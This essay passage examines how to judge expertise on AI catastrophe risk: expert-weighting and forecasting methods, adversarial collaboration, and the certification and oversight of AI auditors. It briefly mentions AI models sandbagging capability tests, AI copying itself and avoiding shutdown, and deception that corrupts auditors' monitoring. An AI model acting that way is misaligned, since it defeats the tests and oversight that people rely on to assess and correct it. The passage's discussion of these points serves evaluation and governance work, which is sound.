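In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, an analyst asks experts the questions that matter along with "seed" questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

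For each question, the expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the four intervals between and beyond these numbers in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Experts can do well without knowing the answers if they know how uncertain they are.

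Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% number | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 45% | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% number | 5% | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.0001 |

To get the calibration score, the analyst first measures how far the observed shares (s1 to s4) are from the expected ones, where N is the number of questions and an empty interval counts as zero:

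2N × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)]

This gives 1.5 for A and 21.1 for B. The analyst then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. For A that probability is 0.68, so there is no reason to doubt A's calibration. For B it is about 1 in 10,000, because seven of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine of them.

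Small differences between good scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts whose answers to ten questions differ only in four middle numbers. One scores 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. The other gets those four numbers exactly right but scores 0.39 because of how the method counts a true value that lands on a boundary.

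An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each of the four intervals, the analyst divides the expected share by the fraction of the whole plausible range that the interval covers, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and multiplies that by the expected share. The analyst then adds up the four results. On a question about a percentage, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

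An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and the analyst can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. Calibration affects the weight far more than information does, so A would get more than 2,000 times B's weight even if B's ranges were three times as informative.

The scores suggest that reputation is an unreliable way to choose experts, since all the people tested had been picked for their knowledge of the subject. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05, a common threshold for an acceptable score. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that less than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

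Cooke and colleagues reanalysed 49 studies with 530 experts to test whether the weights help on new questions. They calculated the weights from about 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted panel in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels' average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54, where perfect calibration would average 0.5.

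Weighting the experts helps less if a minister only wants a best guess. Averaging the experts' middle numbers gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as the weighted panel's. But asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights gave errors only about 1.13 times as large, so most of the improvement came without judging which experts were best.

These tests used held-out questions from the same study. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that true out-of-sample validation is rarely possible, because the quantities that matter usually stay unknown. For AI risk, the seed questions might concern next year's test scores or losses from AI-assisted fraud, which are very different from extinction. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to take exactly the same form as the real ones, but these examples ask for quantities, while extinction either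 happens or doesn't. The version of the model for yes-or-no events has seldom been used and needs many more seed questions. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% would have to answer more than 250 questions about equally unlikely events before even one of those events should be expected to happen.

The answers to AI questions also tend to share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, unexpectedly fast progress in language models made forecasts on several tests wrong at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows by simulation that when seed questions depend on each other like this, the usual score can reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. If every pair of questions in Calleo's model has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more of them can never provide more information than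 about 15 independent questions would.

Calleo also recounts an older criticism that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions. In a subject that spans several fields, like AI risk, this gives the analyst a lot of power over which experts get the most weight. Questions about training runs would favour machine-learning researchers, and questions about treaties would favour political scientists.

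Recent work on AI risk has borrowed parts of the approach. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), specialists estimate how language models of different abilities would change each part of a risk model. They do simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasons. The exercises are meant to help people who are unused to probabilities, not to decide whose estimates count. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models instead of people. The weights were most useful when a model was reliable in some subjects but not others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists calibrating risk estimates against known outcomes as an unresolved challenge. No published study seems to use Cooke's weights to decide which human experts to believe about an AI catastrophe.

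### Predicting the other panel

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for questions beyond 2030, does not require known answers. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters expect everyone else to aim for accuracy, they have reason to do the same.

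Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 with ten questions about the end of that month, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes, one competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and one knew that nobody would score its forecasts.

People lost little accuracy by trying to match the panel. On the main measure, where a lower number means a smaller error, the accuracy group's median was −0.53 and the matching group's was −0.52. The unscored group did worse, at −0.34, and 17 superforecasters did much better, at −0.87. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

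But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so anyone trying to match their forecasts had good reason to try to be accurate. On a question about 2100, nobody can offer either group such a prize in time for it to matter, and each group would be trying to predict the other's forecasts. The experiment therefore supports the method under easier conditions than the ones it is meant for.

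A second study came closer to those conditions. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and earned more for matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their judgments also agreed with later research, such as that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do relatively little. But they thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict.

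The close agreement about the policies gave no sign that the forecasters would greatly underestimate the total number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September of that year.

Reciprocal scoring can even give forecasters a worse score for avoiding a shared error. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%, but both groups have read the same books and put it at 0.5%. A forecaster who correctly reports 5% will be 4.5 percentage points from the other group's median, while one who repeats the common view will get a perfect score. In effect, the method rewards skill at one of Goldman's secondary questions, what other prominent people think, in the hope that answering it requires an answer to the primary one.

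Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. If all three lazily answer zero, none of them can gain by working harder. Avoiding this requires at least one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent, and a shared belief that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. That belief would be unreasonable for AI risk, since specialists and superforecasters argued about it for four months and their estimates still differed eightfold.

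In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to deal with facts that only one person knows. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A large team helps much less when all 50 share a mistaken assumption.

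### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in detail.

The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. In the earlier tournament, all 11 sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of this group.

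Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read material on existential risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's positions.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median changed by a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Some of that change had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the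 public had responded to AI after GPT-4's release.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events, mostly by 2030, that would change people's estimates. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, so they would worry more after such a finding, while concerned participants would worry less without one.

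Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, because the two sides mostly disagreed about what would follow if AI developed these abilities, rather than about whether it would develop them.

Other promising questions tended to matter to only one side. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for either group. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This is sensible if those peers respond to new evidence, but it makes their agreement harder to count as independent support.

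The groups were closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in wellbeing. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, so an official choosing advisers for this century still has to decide which group to believe.

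As a test of expertise, the project could have exposed people who didn't understand the other side, but both groups passed by summarising their opponents' arguments well. Ignorance of the arguments is therefore a less convincing explanation for the sceptics' low estimates, at least among these 22 people. The test can't show which group is right. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broad assumptions, such as the sceptics' expectation that the world usually changes slowly and the concerned group's observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

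### Events that should change an estimate

Conditional questions make the connection between near events and distant risks explicit. A forecaster estimates the chance of a catastrophe if some event happens by a given date, and the chance if it doesn't.

Suppose a minister initially trusts two experts equally. The experts' overall estimates are the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, and the other numbers are invented.

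| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if that happens | 30% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 13.3% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 overall | 20% | 0.12% |

If such an AI appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, so even odds become 8 to 1 in favour of A. If none appears, the ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and the odds shift modestly, to about 61 to 39 in favour of B.

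Suppose the AI does appear. A predicted this better than B did, but its appearance doesn't test A's claim that catastrophe would follow in 30% of such cases, or B's claim that it would follow in 1%. If the minister still trusts those two claims equally, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 15.5%. If the minister now gives A eight times as much weight on everything, the estimate is about 27%. The difference comes entirely from assuming that someone who predicted the AI's abilities well will also be right about their consequences.

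In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters to find better questions, and offered a $1,000 prize for those that proved most valuable. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A question scored well if it was likely to change that estimate a lot, so a question about an alarming event scored badly if the event had almost no chance of happening.

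The questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. One of the best was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The highest-scoring question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. These figures come from very few people, who often made their forecasts in a minute or less.

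Conditional answers also don't necessarily describe causes. Karger and colleagues point out that someone could predict more deaths under a mask mandate while believing that mandates save lives, because governments are more likely to introduce them when a disease is spreading fast. Similarly, an expert might think a catastrophe more likely if governments pass strict AI laws, simply because governments pass such laws when they are frightened.

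The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its LEAP panel about major catastrophes. For many of the questions in its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists had to assume particular scenarios of AI progress, and only forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Refusing to do so would give the minister a reason to doubt a forecaster, although a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

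### Does the skill carry over?

All four tests depend on the assumption that skill on the part people can check carries over to the part they can't. For Cooke's model, there is good evidence that some skill carries over between questions in the same study. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should have had similarly good top scorers and as much variation between members as the real ones. They didn't, and the chance of such a result from luck alone was less than one in a million.

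Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over to a different one. They cite a couple of studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were related. Estimating what would follow from a dangerous AI requires judging how quantities are related, so good scores on simple seed questions may be weak evidence of skill at it.

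Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock in which experts forecast slow-moving political questions 25 years ahead. The experts were much less accurate than over two years, but on at least some types of question they still beat simple extrapolation from past rates. To learn whether short-term scores identify the right people, researchers would also have to check whether the most accurate forecasters after two years were still the most accurate after 25. The 2022 tournament could show only that short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk, not whose estimates were better.

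The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should count towards trust in a forecast for 2100. It also proposes studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than others. Researchers could test this now, using questions whose outcomes they know but the participants don't.

A more direct test would score AI experts in 2027 on their forecasts of what AI systems can do, and use the scores to set how much each expert's opinion counts. The same weights would then be applied to their forecasts on questions about harm and government responses whose answers will be known in 2030 and 2035. The outcomes would need to have several independent causes, so that one surprise about language models couldn't determine the result. If the weighted panel did no better than one in which everyone counted equally, a minister would have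 little reason to give the top scorers' forecasts for 2100 more weight.

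## Who certifies the people who audit AI companies?

Auditors claim less than forecasters, and other people can check most of their claims much sooner. An auditor might report that a company followed its own release procedure in March, or that a model failed to produce working attack code in three weeks of trying. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work in April. Several organisations now want to decide which auditors deserve trust.

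Companies and officials often call this work AI assurance. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who do it or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that it is meant to establish whether AI systems, and the organisations that build them, can be trusted, but disagreed about which activities it includes. Several with experience in fields such as financial services said "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning, while others used it as a convenient word with clients.

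### What an auditor can check

An auditor's simplest job is to check a company against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The auditor can ask who is responsible for each system, look for records of their decisions, and compare the findings with the standard's requirements.

Testing what a model can do is harder. Testers ask it to do something dangerous, such as writing code that breaks into a computer, sometimes with its safety filters switched off. A success shows that the model has the ability, and others can repeat the test to confirm it. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

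Auditors can also check what a company says about itself. If it claims to have tested a model properly before release, they can rerun some of the tests, read the records of the release decision and ask staff whether the decision happened as recorded. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

These questions can be answered now. If one auditor clears a system and another finds an obvious flaw in the same version a month later, the first auditor missed something. Enough cases like this would form the track record Goldman wanted. But somebody has to recheck the audits and publish the results, and most evaluators of advanced AI work under confidential contracts. Some companies don't even name the evaluators they used.

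### Reading too much into a pass

As an invented example, suppose officials see a 20% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An auditor tests the model and finds no such ability. If this auditor catches the ability 60% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't, a pass is about 0.42 times as likely for a model with the ability as for one without it (0.40/0.95). The chance that the model has the ability therefore falls from 20% to about 10%. If the auditor caught it 90% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, the chance would fall to under 3%. The officials therefore need to know how often the auditor misses dangerous abilities, which they can't learn from a list of the auditor's qualifications.

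Even a perfect test of one AI model would leave most of the question about catastrophe unanswered, because it would reveal nothing about next year's model, a rival company's model, or how governments would respond if something went wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes several ways an accurate audit can mislead people about the company as a whole. The public product may be well controlled while staff use a riskier version internally. Engineers may relax a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when built into software that carries out long chains of steps. And a company may guard its public service carefully but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where a thief can copy them and run the model without safeguards.

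As a remedy, the paper proposes that every audit report state its scope, its exclusions and how much confidence readers should place in it. That would help, but one of the paper's sample conclusions is that the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is "currently low". This is a judgement about how likely harm is, so an auditor could verify every company document and still be wrong about it.

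Some evaluators already make forecasts as well as run tests. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the company's future capabilities, based partly on what OpenAI had said privately about its expectations and plans. This was sensible, since tests of a current model go out of date quickly. But METR's skill at running tests doesn't guarantee that its forecasts are accurate.

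Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, which they call the expectations gap. Much of the public believes a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less than that.

### Who does the auditing?

Accountancy and certification firms have the longest experience of checking other companies. They have rules about independence, methods for gathering evidence and experience of keeping clients' information confidential. Many already inspect organisations against international standards and are adding AI standards. In September 2025 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was close to finishing its assessment of the first seven firms, including BSI and LRQA, that want to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Another 12 had applications under way.

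Specialised evaluation organisations know much more about the most advanced models, but they are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI systems, has 15 to 20. It also estimates that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

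The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart is much smaller. The two institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those discoveries are good evidence of competence, though a full track record would also include the problems the institutes missed.

Academic auditors have usually worked from outside, without the company's permission, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they tested face-analysis programs for *Gender Shades*. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a later survey of the field by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini, recommended formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them. Outside auditors have the least reason to please a company, but they also have the least access to its systems. They may lose their accounts or face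 legal threats if their tests break the company's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for those who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

No one group has all the skills that auditing requires. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted technical ability, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing risk, but doubted that anyone would have all three in depth. They preferred teams of specialists to generalists. For example, a sociologist who understands housing discrimination may know best what a fairness test for housing software should measure. In Abbott's terms, the groups seem more likely to divide the labour than to let one of them take full jurisdiction.

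### Certificates for people and certificates for firms

If audits need teams, a personal certificate can cover only part of the work. Two of the best-known certificates come from associations in neighbouring fields. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional), which covers the law and management of AI and requires no auditing experience. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, created the AAIA (Advanced in AI Audit) for people who already hold an auditing qualification. Both use multiple-choice examinations. Like the hospital ethicists' examination, these can show that someone knows the accepted material, but not that they can find a flaw that a company has overlooked or hidden.

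The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions that IAPP's certificate may provide some of the skills an AI auditor needs. It cites no study of whether people with any existing certificate carry out better audits.

A separate system covers firms. UKAS assesses a certification firm against general international rules for such firms. The firm then audits companies and certifies those that manage AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. According to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, by the accountancy body ICAEW, it covers their auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality. ICAEW also thinks one person is unlikely to have all the necessary skills.

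The arrangement gives a buyer some reason to believe that a competent firm audited the company. But the final certificate covers how the company is managed, so a company could earn it honestly and still release a dangerous model.

The interviewees in *Going pro?* supported certifying or accrediting auditors, but disagreed about who should do it. Some worried that it wouldn't make auditors' methods consistent enough to improve the results. Groves and colleagues call certification "not a silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. An employer would learn more from a specialist certificate than from a general one, since someone who audits lending software may know nothing about social media.

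### Britain tries to build a profession

According to the UK government, more than 524 companies offered AI assurance in the country. The market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and employed some 12,500 people. The number of firms depends heavily on the definition. The government's roadmap also mentions an estimate of 161 UK-based firms, and Groves and colleagues put the number of specialist firms at around 80.

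The government found that buyers had no good way to tell which of these firms were useful. Certificates existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and UKAS had accredited none of the organisations that issued them. An unaccredited body can still run a good examination, but buyers have no official check on it. The government also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could themselves lead to harm.

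Officials considered three remedies. They could certify or register individual auditors, certify the methods that auditors use, or accredit the firms that employ them.

Certifying audit methods looked slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average. Auditors also tailor their methods to each client, and best practice is still changing, so a certificate might lead people to assume a consensus that doesn't exist. The problem with accrediting audit firms was that there were few standards to judge them against.

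The government decided that certifying or registering people had the most potential in the near term, but warned that immediately creating a regulated body and a professional standard "may be premature". The caution was justified, because the government's objection to certifying methods also applies to certifying people. If experts don't yet agree on how to carry out a good audit, an examiner can't reliably mark a candidate's answer about it.

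AI auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, but research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms were training their own staff because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. "There's no university course for this," one speaker complained at an event described in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*.

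The government therefore planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. One of its models was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards in a field where people had also long argued about certification.

Nine months later, in June 2026, ministers launched a consortium to do the work for an initial term of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the trade association leads a separate group of industry advisers.

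BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration, probably involving a public register
- requirements for the information that auditors need from companies
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
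- recommendations on how the profession should grow

The list doesn't include a test of whether registered auditors find more problems than unregistered ones. The National Physical Laboratory runs a new Centre for AI Measurement, but the centre aims to improve the measurement of AI systems, not of their auditors.

In September 2026 the consortium was still working on the code and the skills framework, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for an event to review progress. The field still had no agreed list of competencies and no professional body. The government had planned to start taking applications in spring 2026 for an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but techUK was still asking in the notice what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

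Several of the consortium's members have an interest in what it decides. BSI has a certification business, UKAS accredits certification firms, and BCS had long recommended much of what went into the roadmap. BCS has also taken its case to the public, as Abbott would expect. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults for a BCS report, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, and half thought an independent body "such as BCS" should uphold those standards, according to Engineering Council's *Industry news*. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, urged the AI industry in September 2026 to become more professional so that the public could be confident its products are safe.

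BCS may still be right, and a profession has to get its first organisers from somewhere. But a poll can show only that people would find a register reassuring. Whether a register should reassure them depends on how good its auditors are, and the evidence on that is poor. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) summarises a report that found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance work, and a continuing reliance on companies and public bodies to assess themselves.

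Neither METR nor Apollo is a founding member of the consortium, whose plans cover AI in general, from banking to health care. Its register could become a good guide to who can audit a hospital's diagnostic software, but it is not meant to certify who can advise a minister on human extinction.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, many of them from evaluation organisations and universities, published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for auditing the leading AI companies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much an auditor has verified rather than taken on trust.

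| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some internal information | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
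| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with authority to examine anything in the company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and computing hardware, with inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

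The levels measure confidence in the audit rather than the safety of the company. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 and the top two levels possibly in 2027 with heavy investment, though they stress that their estimates of dates and costs are uncertain.

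Explicit levels are more informative than the word "audited", which could describe anything from a three-week test to years of inspection. But AAL-1 is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it, and some fields wouldn't call that an audit.

The plan relies on accredited auditors from AAL-2 upwards, so it also proposes a way to accredit them. Applicants would first have to show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. An organisation could gain accreditation through its accredited staff and its quality controls. People without accreditation could still do technical analysis on an audit, partly so that newcomers could learn. The plan also suggests extra training for academic researchers, who have many of the necessary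 skills and fewer ties to the industry.

A separate body would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, withdraw credentials and fine offenders. Several governments could appoint board members, and many of the members would come from outside AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry controls the body.

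The risk of capture is serious. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which evaluate AI and could gain from rules that require more evaluation. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, helped found a forum of evaluators, and the paper recommends that forum's first standard. The co-authors know this work better than almost anyone, but a programme they designed might, like the hospital ethicists' examination, mostly test whether newcomers work as they do.

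An overseer with the power to inspect could do better by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The plan suggests this, as well as checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. But auditors who trained together may agree because they all miss the same flaw. An overseer could learn more by planting known flaws in a test system and counting how many each auditor finds. Comparing the counts for accredited auditors with those for equally experienced unaccredited ones would then show whether accreditation identifies better auditors.

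### How the European Union decides who is qualified

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

The code requires qualified evaluators to have expertise in the particular risk, experience evaluating models, adequate security and a commitment to protect confidential information. A biologist with the right experience can therefore qualify without passing an exam in AI governance. But the code also leaves a lot to the company's judgement, because "expertise" and "experience" can be interpreted broadly.

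*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the code's duty to use outside evaluators applies only if a company can find qualified ones. With so few specialists, that could be a large exception. A stricter definition of "qualified" would keep out more weak evaluators but make it easier for companies to say they had found nobody. At the time of the paper, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code.

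### Access and payment

Auditors need a company's cooperation. The UK government found that firms may withhold information because they fear exposing trade secrets or don't know what an auditor needs. Most evaluators of frontier models can only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would. Researchers have tried secure computing environments that let auditors run tests without seeing the company's secrets or showing it the tests. These trials, which involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, have so far used only small systems not in commercial service.

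AI companies usually decide who gets access to their models, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them even if they take no money. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that an independent party settle disputes. An auditor who depends on the company for future work would find it hard to follow that advice.

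Payment creates the same pressure more directly. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if more than 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. An auditor who worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least ten clients of equal size to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. There may not be enough such companies willing to pay. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take other kinds of client.

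Many of the most knowledgeable people own shares in AI companies, often because they used to work there. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Under the paper's proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in a company they audit, but other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them.

Sources differ on which auditors count as independent. Groves and colleagues reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company, and call an auditor the company hires a "second party". *Frontier AI Auditing* calls both kinds third parties, as long as they are free of certain conflicts of interest. Under the stricter definition, many audits that companies describe as third-party do not qualify.

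Insurers could pay the auditors instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Governments could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which of these would work best and didn't recommend one, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before AI auditing became a much larger business.

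## How do courts and international bodies choose their experts?

Judges and governments need advice before AI auditing or forecasting becomes a settled profession, so they use procedures that they mostly developed for other subjects to choose experts. An American judge examines each opinion an expert witness wants to give, and can admit some and exclude others. The United Nations chose 40 people for its panel on AI and let them decide what opinions to give.

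### The American test for expert testimony

In US federal trials each side hires its own expert witnesses, and the judge decides what the jury may hear from them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, a person can qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so a mechanic with no degree can be an expert on brakes. The side that calls the witness must also show that each of the following is more likely than not:

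- the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the testimony is based on enough facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

A judge could therefore accept that a cardiologist is highly qualified and still keep the cardiologist's hunch about one patient's heart attack from the jury.

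US judges often use the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether to admit an expert's testimony. In that case, two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the manufacturer objected to their experts' methods. Until then, many courts had asked only whether a method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court made that one consideration among several, along with whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it before publication, and how often it gave wrong answers. That error rate is unknown for forecasts of human extinction. The list is flexible, however, and the Court later required judges to assess experts who aren't scientists as well.

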